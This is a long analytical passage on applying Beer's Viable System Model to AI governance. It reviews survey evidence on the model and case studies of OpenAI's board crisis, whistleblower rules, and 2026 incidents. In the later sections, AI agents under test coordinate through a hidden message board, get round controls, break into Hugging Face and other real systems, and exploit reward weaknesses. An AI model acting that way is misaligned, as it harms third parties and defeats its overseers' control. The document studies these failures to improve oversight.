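Defenders of the VSM reply, reasonably, that System 5 sets an organization's purpose, which can be more than survival. Beer himself complained about managers who pursued short-term profit instead of viability. The directors could decide that their company will not gamble with strangers' lives, and the VSM would then help them find out whether their staff were keeping to that policy. Espinosa (2023), one of the model's leading proponents, writes that organizations can become more resilient and govern themselves sustainably when their values include sustainability and social responsibility. But the good result then depends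 on those values, because the same channels would also serve directors who had decided to take the gamble.

A company that ruins its surroundings may also ruin itself, so a competent System 4 should warn of public anger, lawsuits and new laws. This protects outsiders somewhat, but only to the extent that they can hurt the company in return. Suppose a regulator had a 50% chance of detecting an unsafe release and would close the company if it did. The developer's chance of surviving the release would fall from 99% to just under 50%, and waiting would become a much better choice. The same selfish directors would now behave safely because of a change at the level above the company, with no change to any channel inside it.

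### Making society the system in focus

Beer's followers can therefore answer that anyone worried about the public has chosen the wrong system in focus. Recursion continues upward from the company to the industry, the country and, in Beer's account, the planet. If society is the system in focus, the developer is one of its operating units, and the people it might harm are inside the system. A developer that grows too powerful for anyone to restrain is then an example of System 1 dominating, one of the faults in Pérez Ríos's catalogue.

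This reply is strong because it lets the VSM describe the danger and gives a reason to interfere with a developer that is running well by its own standards. Beer held that the higher functions should intervene only as much as they need to in order to hold the whole together, which in this case might be a good deal. He also warned against intervening too little after a company takeover. A buyer that leaves a new subsidiary with all its old freedom is "very likely to be the subject of a reverse takeover bid". Governments that rely on AI developers for advice, technology and economic growth might face a similar risk.

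But viability at the level of society means that society survives. A country of 300 million people would survive a disaster that killed 10,000 of them, and its government and economy might hardly falter. Moving up to this level includes the victims in the system, but it doesn't make their deaths a failure of viability. Counting those deaths as unacceptable in themselves requires a separate standard, such as the list of unacceptable losses that begins an STPA.

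Somebody also has to act as society's System 5. Allende's answer was the people, which is harder to apply to AI because people in many countries use the same models and might suffer from the same disaster. American voters can replace a government that regulates American developers too weakly, but voters in Kenya or Brazil can't, though their own governments may be able to restrict what those developers sell there.

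The VSM does not specify which of these groups ought to decide; its System 5 is whoever actually settles policy. Beer acknowledged the difficulty when he added to the Allende story that perhaps the president embodies the people, or perhaps "a gang of thugs" takes over the presidency, as happened in 1973. The military junta then settled policy, so in Beer's terms it held System 5, however little right it had to. Similarly, if a government approved whatever the largest developers recommended, those developers would hold part of society's System 5 without being elected.

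Popper thought that asking who should rule was a mistake, since any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent. He preferred to ask how institutions can keep such rulers from doing too much damage. For AI, this would mean checking whether anybody outside a developer can stop a release, whether the public can remove that person, and whether the developer can get around both checks. A VSM diagnosis could help answer these questions, for instance by showing that the regulator would hear of a release too late to stop it, but it can't justify the belief that someone outside the company should have that power.

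### Whose missing channel?

If the system in focus can be either a company or a society, the diagnostician's choice between them can determine whether a channel appears in the diagnosis. Beer acknowledged that identifying System 5 depends on the purposes an observer attributes to the system, and he called these purposes "probably idiosyncratic". He recalled that the worst confusion of his career was over the purpose of a health system, on which there were as many opinions as interests involved. In his view, the VSM exposed such disagreements rather than creating them.

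Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" still depends on the observer's judgment. An AI developer releases products, publishes safety research, pays salaries and uses electricity, and the observer has to choose which of these to call its purpose.

Suppose two consultants examine the same developer. One takes the company as the system in focus and assumes its purpose is to sell reliable products. She finds that test results reach the chief executive promptly and in full, and concludes that no channel is missing. The other takes society as the system in focus and assumes its purpose includes protecting the public. He finds that the regulator sees only the company's reports about itself, and concludes that a System 3* is missing. The consultants agree about which messages were sent but disagree about who should have received them.

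A claim that a channel is missing has two parts. The factual part, that information does not get from one place to another, is true or false regardless of who is looking. The other part, that it should get there, depends on a purpose and a boundary. A building inspector who reports a missing fire exit also relies on a purpose, but the building code has already settled that purpose and the number of exits. AI developers have only the beginnings of such a code, so the diagnostician has more to justify.

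Jackson's preferred reading of the VSM suits this kind of claim. As Beckford explains, Jackson accepted that observers choose a system's identity and purpose, but held that certain structural laws apply once they have chosen. The second consultant could then say that if the regulator is to protect the public, it needs test results from someone the company does not control. An opponent could dispute this by pointing to regulators who have protected the public with company reports alone.

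Raúl Espejo and Roger Harnden, two of Beer's followers, read the model more loosely, as an aid to conversations about complex social issues. Harwood (1993), in *Organisational Change, Quality and Cybernetics*, follows them in caring less about whether a doctrine is true than about a coherent way of thinking and acting. This approach may suit a workshop where managers have to agree on what to change, but it would be a poor basis for a regulator's finding against a developer, because a diagnosis that only has to start a useful conversation can hardly be wrong.

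Critics can also complain that the looser reading makes the VSM too general, since a skilled user could fit it to almost anything. Thomas, who defends Beer, finds it hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model of a social organization, because any such organization's survival depends on a great many conditions. Beckford responds to a related criticism, that the VSM gives an impoverished picture of organizations, by saying that every model does and that users enrich it with detail from the case. This is true, but two users may add different details and reach different diagnoses.

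Whoever pays for the diagnosis usually chooses its boundary. A chief executive who commissions one will probably want to know how the company can perform better, and a consultant can answer that without considering the public. The consultant should at least state the purpose and boundary at the start, then repeat the diagnosis with a different boundary. Some faults will show up both times. For example, a launch committee that has no time to read its test reports is a problem for both the company and the public. A regulator's lack of independent test results may appear only in the second diagnosis, and the chief executive may reasonably ask who decided that the regulator should have them.

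## Whether studies of organizations support the model

Consultants and academics have published many case studies of the VSM, but few researchers have checked whether organizations with stronger versions of Beer's functions do better. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, made the largest attempt, surveying 261 companies and business units. They tried to refute Beer's claim that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability, and concluded that they had failed.

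### A survey at a business congress

Schwaninger and Scheef tested a questionnaire on 53 people, cut it by about a third, and gave the shorter version to people at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria. They collected 349 complete questionnaires, of which 261 met their quality criteria. Most respondents were senior managers, including chief executives and owners, and each described their own company or business unit.

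Forty questions covered Beer's functions. The topics included whether operating units were responsible for their own profits (System 1), whether the company held regular meetings (System 2), whether managers regularly checked progress towards agreed goals (System 3), whether the company adapted its strategy after studying the outside world (System 4), and whether it had clearly stated principles (System 5).

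Schwaninger and Scheef used organizational culture as a stand-in for viability because a questionnaire can't establish whether a company will survive. Respondents rated their company on eleven five-point scales between opposites such as open and closed, moral and immoral, or modest and arrogant. Schwaninger and Scheef chose these traits because earlier writers had linked them to long-lived companies. They expected immoral conduct to harm a company eventually, even if the company prospered for a while.

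They then ran a regression to estimate how the culture score changes with each function when the other functions and the company's age and size stay the same. The coefficients below are statistically significant at the 5% level unless marked "n.s.".

| Function | All 261 companies | 181 companies with 50 or more people | 80 companies with fewer than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
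| System 2 | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| System 3, including System 3* | −0.059 (n.s.) | −0.003 (n.s.) | −0.190 |
| System 4 | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 (n.s.) |
| System 5 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 were associated with a better culture, as Schwaninger and Scheef had predicted, but System 3 was not. Together with company age and size, the systems accounted for 48.5% of the variation in culture scores across all the companies.

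That is a high figure for a survey, but the survey's design can explain some of it. The same person rated both the functions and the culture, so a manager who was proud of the company would tend to rate both highly. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge this and recommend using different informants in future. Some of the questions also overlap. A company that adapts its strategy to outside changes scores well on System 4, and its manager will naturally call its culture "adaptive". Shared values count towards System 2, and a company that has them will probably seem "coherent".

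Financial results could have provided a more independent check. The questionnaire covered growth, growth compared with the industry, and equity as a share of the company's capital. The findings were inconclusive, and Schwaninger and Scheef did not pursue them because the figures described past performance. That is a fair reason, but without the financial results, culture is the only evidence of viability.

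The survey also covered only organizations that still existed, so nobody could check whether companies that had failed would have scored differently.

The survey also could not really test whether the five functions are necessary or sufficient. Schwaninger and Scheef called a function strongly developed if it scored above 3 on a five-point scale. They counted 212 organizations with no strongly developed function, 88 with one, 34 with two, 15 with three and 4 with four. No organization had all five, so the survey could not show whether all five are enough. If a low score means that a function is missing, 212 organizations were surviving without any of them. A defender of the model could reply that those functions were present but weak, but in that case the survey did not test what happens when one is absent.

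Schwaninger and Scheef also predicted that companies with uneven scores would do worse, as Beer's rules about balance suggest, but they found no significant effect. The overall level of the functions mattered instead, as one would also expect if the questionnaire mostly measured whether a company was well run. A general checklist of good management might have predicted culture just as well, but the survey did not include one for comparison.

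The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The counts of strongly developed functions add up to 353 organizations, more than the 261 in the main analysis and even the 349 complete questionnaires. A misprint in one of the counts probably doesn't explain this, because the published average of 0.61 strong functions per organization matches the total of 353. Some later analyses cover 273 companies. The main result may well hold despite these discrepancies, but a reader can't tell which companies the summary figures describe.

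Schwaninger and Scheef also tested whether the forty questions fell into five groups, one for each function. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, was 0.80, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Another measure was acceptable, and using fewer groups gave a worse fit. Managers' answers therefore give some support for distinguishing five functions, but not for a sixth, the audit channel.

### What happened to the audit channel

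The most important result for safety review is that Schwaninger and Scheef could not statistically distinguish System 3*, the audit channel, from System 3. They merged the two, so their survey did not test whether a separate audit channel is worth having.

The six questions meant to measure System 3* covered internal audits, management audits, special studies or surveys, "management by wandering around", cultural events such as sports and excursions, and informal meetings over coffee or lunch. Beer's followers count informal contact as part of System 3*, since a manager may learn things over lunch that no report contains. But frequent outings could raise a company's score as much as rigorous audits could. The questions did not cover whether auditors arrived unannounced or had ever contradicted a unit's own report.

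Schwaninger and Scheef combined these six questions with nine about System 3, most of them on setting goals, allocating resources and sending figures to senior management. One of the nine was whether the company had set alarm thresholds for its operating units and reported any breach to senior management. This is close to Beer's algedonic channel, but it was combined with the other questions, so the survey didn't test alarms separately either.

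The failure to tell the two functions apart does not mean that they do the same job. Companies that manage their operations closely may also audit them more, just as buildings with fire extinguishers tend to have smoke alarms. It might be hard to separate extinguishers and alarms statistically in a survey of buildings, even though only the alarms can wake people up.

The negative result for the merged function is also less serious than it looks. On its own, System 3 correlated positively with culture, at about 0.4. The relationship turned negative only in the regression, because System 3 also correlated with Systems 2, 4 and 5, at 0.5 to 0.6.

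Suppose that four bakery chains fill in the survey. Two plan well and score 4 and 5 for control and 9 and 8 for culture. The other two plan badly and score 1 and 2 for control and 4 and 3 for culture. Across all four, more control goes with a better culture. But a regression compares chains that plan equally well, and in each of those pairs the chain with more control has the worse culture.

In the full survey, System 3's negative coefficient was small and not significant at the 5% level. A regression calculated from the published correlations alone, several of which are rounded to one decimal place, gives System 3 a slightly positive coefficient of about 0.07. The safest reading is that System 3 had no clear effect overall. The result for small companies is stronger, but it could mean either that heavy control worsens the atmosphere or that owners add controls when the atmosphere is already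 bad.

Schwaninger and Scheef offer another explanation. They suspect that central management now works increasingly through teams, networks and virtual structures, which their questions did not capture. This may be true, but they also deny that the questions were deficient, because they had derived them carefully from the theory. These two views are hard to reconcile. They had also said they would follow Popper's principle of trying to refute a theory, but when one of the five functions failed its test, they questioned the measurements for that function and not for the four that had passed.

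### Start-ups, Siemens and software projects

Two earlier doctoral theses from Schwaninger's university, St. Gallen in Switzerland, had tried something similar. Schwaninger and Scheef report that one of them, Crisan Tran (2006), surveyed start-up companies and received 104 completed questionnaires. The results were ambiguous, though System 4 had a significant positive influence on viability. Many of the founders had great difficulty telling Systems 3, 4 and 5 apart, probably because the same few people did all three jobs.

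Frost (2005) studied communities of practice, groups of employees who share knowledge about a subject, at the engineering company Siemens. He found a strong correlation between Beer's functions and how long the communities lasted, a measure much closer to what Beer meant by viability than a culture score is. However, a group inside a company doesn't have to find customers or cover its own costs, so the result may not apply to whole companies. Schwaninger and Scheef considered the evidence from both theses limited, mainly because the data were scarce.

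Puche Regaliza (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of viable systems model on software projects*, studied a more practical outcome, the success of software projects, which he measured by deadlines, cost and quality. He approached 42 technology companies in the Spanish region of Castilla y León, and 40 agreed to interviews of about 75 minutes on their most recently completed software project.

System 1 (0.78) and System 4 (1.14) had significant positive effects on success. System 3, which again included System 3*, had a small positive effect (0.12) that was not significant. Systems 2 (−0.67) and 5 (−0.81) had negative effects that were also not significant. Puche Regaliza suggests that close-knit project teams need little formal coordination, and that rigid coordination may even hinder them. He also notes that the same people often performed Systems 3, 4 and 5, which makes the systems' effects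 hard to separate.

Forty projects are too few for a model this complicated, and Puche Regaliza warns that his method of estimation is reliable only with large samples. To make the model workable, he kept only two questions for each function. His description of the overlap between questions suggests that the two he kept for System 3 asked whether System 3* existed and how good it was. If so, 0.12 is the closest thing to a published estimate of what an audit channel contributes. But its margin of error runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.49, so the true effect could be substantial, absent or harmful.

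The Austrian and Spanish surveys have conflicting results for Systems 2 and 5, and neither shows a clear benefit from System 3. System 4 has the most consistent support, with positive results among start-ups, software projects and the Austrian companies as a whole, so it is some cause for concern that AI developers' safety documents contain so little about who performs it. But the surveys are not independent, since Puche Regaliza adapted questions from Crisan Tran and Frost, and Schwaninger and Scheef also built on their work. All of the surveys covered success or survival, not harm to outsiders.

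Empirical tests have long been scarce in cybernetics. Puche Regaliza cites Van der Zouwen's 1996 review of 44 cybernetic studies, only 12% of which used data to test hypotheses drawn from the theory.

### Case studies that fit

Most of the evidence for the VSM consists of case studies. In a careful example, *Using the Viable System Model to Study IT Governance Dynamics*, Huygh and De Haes (2018) studied how Acerta, a Belgian payroll and human-resources company with more than 1,300 employees, makes decisions about its IT. They interviewed four people and were able to place every practice they identified somewhere in the VSM, at the level of the whole company and of its business divisions.

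When an IT incident is rated "very high", Acerta's software automatically emails the entire executive committee, which is a working algedonic channel. The company uses outside IT auditors and simulated crises for System 3*. When Acerta began a particularly complex project to replace its payroll software, the supervisory board set up a special committee to monitor the project. Huygh and De Haes see this as the board increasing its own variety to match the project's.

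But the researchers chose Acerta because they knew it had recently put a lot of effort into IT governance. The chief information officer, who had designed the arrangement, sponsored the study and led them to the other three interviewees. The researchers did not measure whether Acerta made better IT decisions than other companies or than it had before. Their longer article, *Investigating IT Governance through the Viable System Model* (2019), uses the VSM to explain why IT governance can keep creating value for a business. A single company that fits the model can illustrate this explanation but not confirm it.

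A company's fit with the VSM is weak evidence that its governance is effective, because badly governed companies may fit too. Suppose a skilled analyst could map 95% of companies with effective IT governance onto the VSM, and 90% of companies with ineffective governance. Learning that a company fits should then raise a 50% belief that its governance is effective to only about 51%. Finding a committee for each of Beer's functions at an AI developer would likewise be almost no evidence that the company would stop a dangerous AI model.

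A diagnosis that finds something missing looks more informative, but the diagnostician usually knows how things turned out. *A Systematic Review of the Viable System Model*, by Fathi, Birami and colleagues (2025), describes Pollock and Steen's (2021) comparison of the Norwegian and British responses to COVID-19. Pollock and Steen found faults in both countries, but especially in Britain's fragmented response, and linked them to higher mortality and public distrust. By 2021 everybody knew which country had fared worse, and a researcher who knows that will look harder for faults there, although the faults may well have been real.

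Schwaninger and Scheef say they know of no report of an unsuccessful application of the VSM. This is one of the best reasons to distrust the case studies, though they don't treat it as a problem. Pfiffner (2010), in *Five experiences with the viable system model*, draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects he and his colleagues carried out over seven years. If each of 100 projects had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that none failed would be less than 1 in 30,000. It is far more likely that some projects failed and nobody wrote about them.

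This doesn't require dishonesty. Consultants have little reason to publish a failure, and their clients have even less reason to let them. Some authors also set out to persuade. One stated aim of *Organization from a systemic perspective* (2010), a study of the Swiss Youth Hostel Association, is to demonstrate the value of looking at an organization cybernetically. Such a study can usefully teach managers how to apply the model, but it wasn't designed to test whether the model works. Pfiffner calls for more testing.

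### Evidence since 2016

No larger survey of Beer's functions appears to have followed Schwaninger and Scheef's, and none appears to have tested System 3* separately. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) reports that case studies and a large-scale empirical study support the VSM, but the large study may be the same Austrian survey. Other work uses statistics alongside the VSM without testing it. For example, *Determining the Factors to Improve Sustainable Performance in a Medium-Sized Organization* (2024) tests a different model of what improves performance, then uses the VSM to recommend changes.

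Fathi and colleagues reviewed 21 studies selected from more than 800 records. They found that most relied on simulations or conceptual models, that findings often came from single cases, and that long-term studies were missing. They still conclude that the VSM makes organizations more resilient and adaptable, which is more than such studies can establish. For instance, a simulation in which VSM-style management performs well may only reflect its designers' assumptions about management.

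One of the 21 studies did follow up on its advice. Chan (2011) used the VSM to diagnose a small clothing company in Hong Kong and found, among other faults, that it had no auditing mechanisms. The company then used a second method, which ranks alternatives against several criteria, to help choose a new structure in which it outsourced quality control, shipping and production. Over the next 15 months it became more adaptable, expanded its range and kept its clients, though its profit margins fell. This is better evidence than a diagram, but Chan did not compare the company with a similar one. The benefits might also have come from the ranking method or the outsourcing rather than the VSM.

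The most promising data come from an engineering company that has used parts of the VSM since 2016. GWS (2026), a German society for business and social cybernetics, published minutes of a talk about it by Carola Ritzinger-Roll, who is studying whether company figures can measure viability. The VSM helped staff see that some feedback loops were incomplete, which had caused recurring problems between departments. The company also created an emergency chat for each project, modelled on the algedonic channel, so staff can get help from managers quickly and leave a record of what happened.

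Ritzinger-Roll has analysed 15 indicators covering 2003 to 2024. The number of orders fell, while revenue and the time spent on each order rose, which suggests that the company moved towards fewer, more demanding projects. It might have done this without the VSM, since foreign competitors can do simpler work much more cheaply. Changes in the company's software and in what it measured also make the early and late figures hard to compare. The participants did not settle how to prove that a particular intervention had worked. Still, most case studies have less evidence than these figures from before and after 2016, and the chat records could show whether problems now reach managers sooner.

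### How to test an audit channel fairly

Researchers who wanted to test System 3* would first have to measure it separately. They could count how often someone examined a unit's work without going through its managers, how many of these checks were unannounced, and how often the findings contradicted the unit's own report. They would need to exclude coffee meetings and put internal auditors who report to the board, not to System 3, in a separate category.

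They would also need an outcome measure that doesn't depend on the audits. The number of faults found is a bad one, because better auditors find more faults. In the bakery chain, an outside laboratory could test the bread and the fridges in all twenty shops on the same days, whether or not an inspector had visited.

The comparison should vary the channel and keep the amount of attention the same. Half the shops, chosen at random, could get unannounced inspections, and the other half could get the same number of hours of help in checking and writing their managers' reports. If the inspected shops then had fewer faults, the separate channel would be the likely reason. Without the help for the second group, any improvement might come just from the extra attention.

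Twenty shops would be far too few to detect a plausible effect of inspections. If 20% of units normally have a serious fault each year and inspections halve this to 10%, researchers would need about 200 units in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 2% of units normally have a serious fault and inspections halve that, they would need about 2,300 in each group.

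There will never be 400 leading AI developers to compare, but a single developer carries out many training runs and tests, and could randomly assign each one to direct inspection or to a more thorough version of the usual report. To study rare and serious faults, it could plant harmless errors, such as a test report that describes the wrong version of a model, and count how many the auditors and the ordinary reviewers each catch. The staff who plant the errors should not tell either group where they are. Because auditors could catch every error without changing any decision, the staff should also record what senior managers do about each one before the managers learn that it was planted.

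## Whether warnings failed to arrive or were overruled

No AI developer appears to have tested its reviewers with planted errors, so the best evidence of what happens to warnings comes from public episodes. For each episode, we can ask whether a channel existed, whether the warning arrived in time, whether the recipient could act on it, and whether they did.

If cyberneticians are right about the usual fault, most failures should involve warnings that had no route or came too late. If the critics are right about power, most warnings should arrive, but the recipients should lack the authority to act or decline to use it. Some failures will fit neither account, because a person with both the facts and the authority can misjudge a warning. The answer also depends on which recipient is considered, since a warning may reach the engineer on call but not the chief executive.

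### OpenAI's board before November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a six-member board that included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board could dismiss Altman, but it relied on him for much of its information.

Helen Toner, another director, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

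Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, gives two examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and OpenAI's independent directors heard about it from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

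The directors' channel for warnings ran through Altman, the person they were supposed to oversee. If he knew about the India test and did not tell them, more board meetings would not have helped. If he did not know, he lacked a channel too. Internal auditors who report to the board, as Schuett proposes, would have helped in either case.

In October 2023 two executives came to the board with complaints about Altman and, according to Toner, sent screenshots to support them. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, testified two years later in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, mostly using material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

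Sutskever kept quiet for that year because he did not expect the other directors to act. He sat on the board himself, so he could hardly have had a shorter channel to it, but an outsider who saw only his silence might conclude that a channel was missing. Power can therefore stop a warning before anyone sends it, and the failure may then look like a channel problem.

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, and many expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, had left the board.

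This case supports the critics most clearly. The warnings reached the directors, who used their legal authority to act, but people with more practical power reversed the decision. A cybernetician could reply that the directors had no channel to staff and investors, who had to judge the dismissal from a short, vague announcement. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, though probably not those whose main concern was the share sale.

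Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens when directors try to remove a popular chief executive than of what would happen if they tried to delay a dangerous model.

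### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. *Fortune* reported that the team never got its promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

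Leike had a channel for his warnings, because he ran the team and argued with the people who allocated the computing power. In VSM terms, the dispute could count as System 3 giving future safety work too little computing power in order to serve current products, but it would still not be a failure of information. OpenAI's leaders may have had good reasons to refuse some of his requests, since every team wanted more chips, and nobody has published how many chips each team received.

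The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. The company had used its power to close the channel from former employees to the public.

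Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and should have. In effect, he was claiming that no channel had brought him the warning. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. His signature shows that the documents reached him but not that he read them, so it is hard to say whether this warning arrived. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that a team had noticed the problem about a month before the story came out. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not take their shares and had released most of them from the promise. OpenAI may have been about to do so anyway, but the press coverage clearly sped up the change.

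In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing promises not to criticize, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also asked developers not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them well enough, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

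OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee for safety. But both belonged to the company. The signatories wanted a route that the company could not close because they distrusted the people in charge. Their letter therefore combines the two accounts, since it proposes a new channel as the remedy for a problem of power.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, meets part of this demand. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to risks that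 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is an improvement on 2022, because a chief executive can no longer lawfully keep such a report from the board indefinitely, but a quarterly summary is far too slow to warn of urgent problems.

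In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for confidential reports about breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches.

These laws mainly help warnings arrive. They make warnings safer to send and limit how long a company can withhold them, but they don't require anyone who receives one to stop a model. An employee who is worried about something lawful and less than catastrophic may still have no protection beyond what the company promises.

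### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records in unusual detail who noticed what. Weeks before the break-in, agents had turned a server for storing software into a message board to exchange information and files.

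| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Unknown |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert followed a server failure, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control | Staff took the server offline, closed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
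| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies established the link |

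The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. By then, somebody at OpenAI had known about the message board for more than six weeks. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Responders had identified the message board only eight days earlier. This is strong evidence for the cyberneticians, because somebody at the company had the knowledge and it did not reach the people who needed it.

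The alert of June 27 is harder to classify. It reached the on-call staff responsible for such alerts two weeks before the break-in, and they decided the test could continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI both missed and failed to act on. There is no public sign that a manager overruled anyone. The on-call staff may have misjudged the danger or been unsure whether they had the authority to halt a research project. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides to pause or terminate such activity, which suggests this had not been clear enough. It does not appear to have published how many similar alerts the same staff were handling that month, so we can't tell whether they were overloaded.

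Staff responded quickly on July 5, but they saw the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. They did not treat the agents' behaviour as a reason to keep the tests closed, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In Beer's terms, the alerts were poor transducers because they could signal a network scan or a server failure, but not that the agents were working together to get around the company's controls.

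OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on July 21, that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. It also credited Hugging Face's staff and agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion on their side. Both claims can be true, because the July 19 alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then, so an outside company noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

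OpenAI's accounts also omit the date when Altman or any director first heard of the message board, so they cannot show whether the company has a working algedonic channel to its board. Executives did receive regular reports during the response, and by July 21 the company was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its remedies fit well with the diagnosis that a channel for warnings was missing. They include a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, a route for escalating them, and named teams that must take part. OpenAI also promised to settle who may stop a test, which goes further because it gives someone the power to act on a warning as well as receive it.

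California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. If he is right, the failure came before the alerts, and they matter less because better containment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whether or not anybody read a warning. OpenAI's findings partly support him. In one training run, some agents received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have taught them to do it again.

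### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

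Staff began the review on July 23, saw signs of trouble and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They identified all three incidents the next day. On July 27 they notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organizations, but reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

The evidence had been in the test transcripts for up to three months, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had spotted it. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. In one incident, the Python Package Index, a public library of software, automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but Anthropic still didn't know about the incident.

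The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. An audit of a random 2% of those runs would have had about an 11% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.98^6). Anthropic's targeted search found them within two days, but its staff knew to look for internet access because OpenAI had just described what its own agents had done.

A channel did work across the sector, then, because one developer's public admission prompted another to check. Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The channel depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish, and Hugging Face's announcement had made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senate Bill 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack.

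The critics' account explains little of what happened at Anthropic. Once staff knew, they stopped the tests within a day, and no one is known to have objected. However, suspending tests temporarily is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a product.

### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether safety results can stop a product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company dropped the release after the model did badly in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

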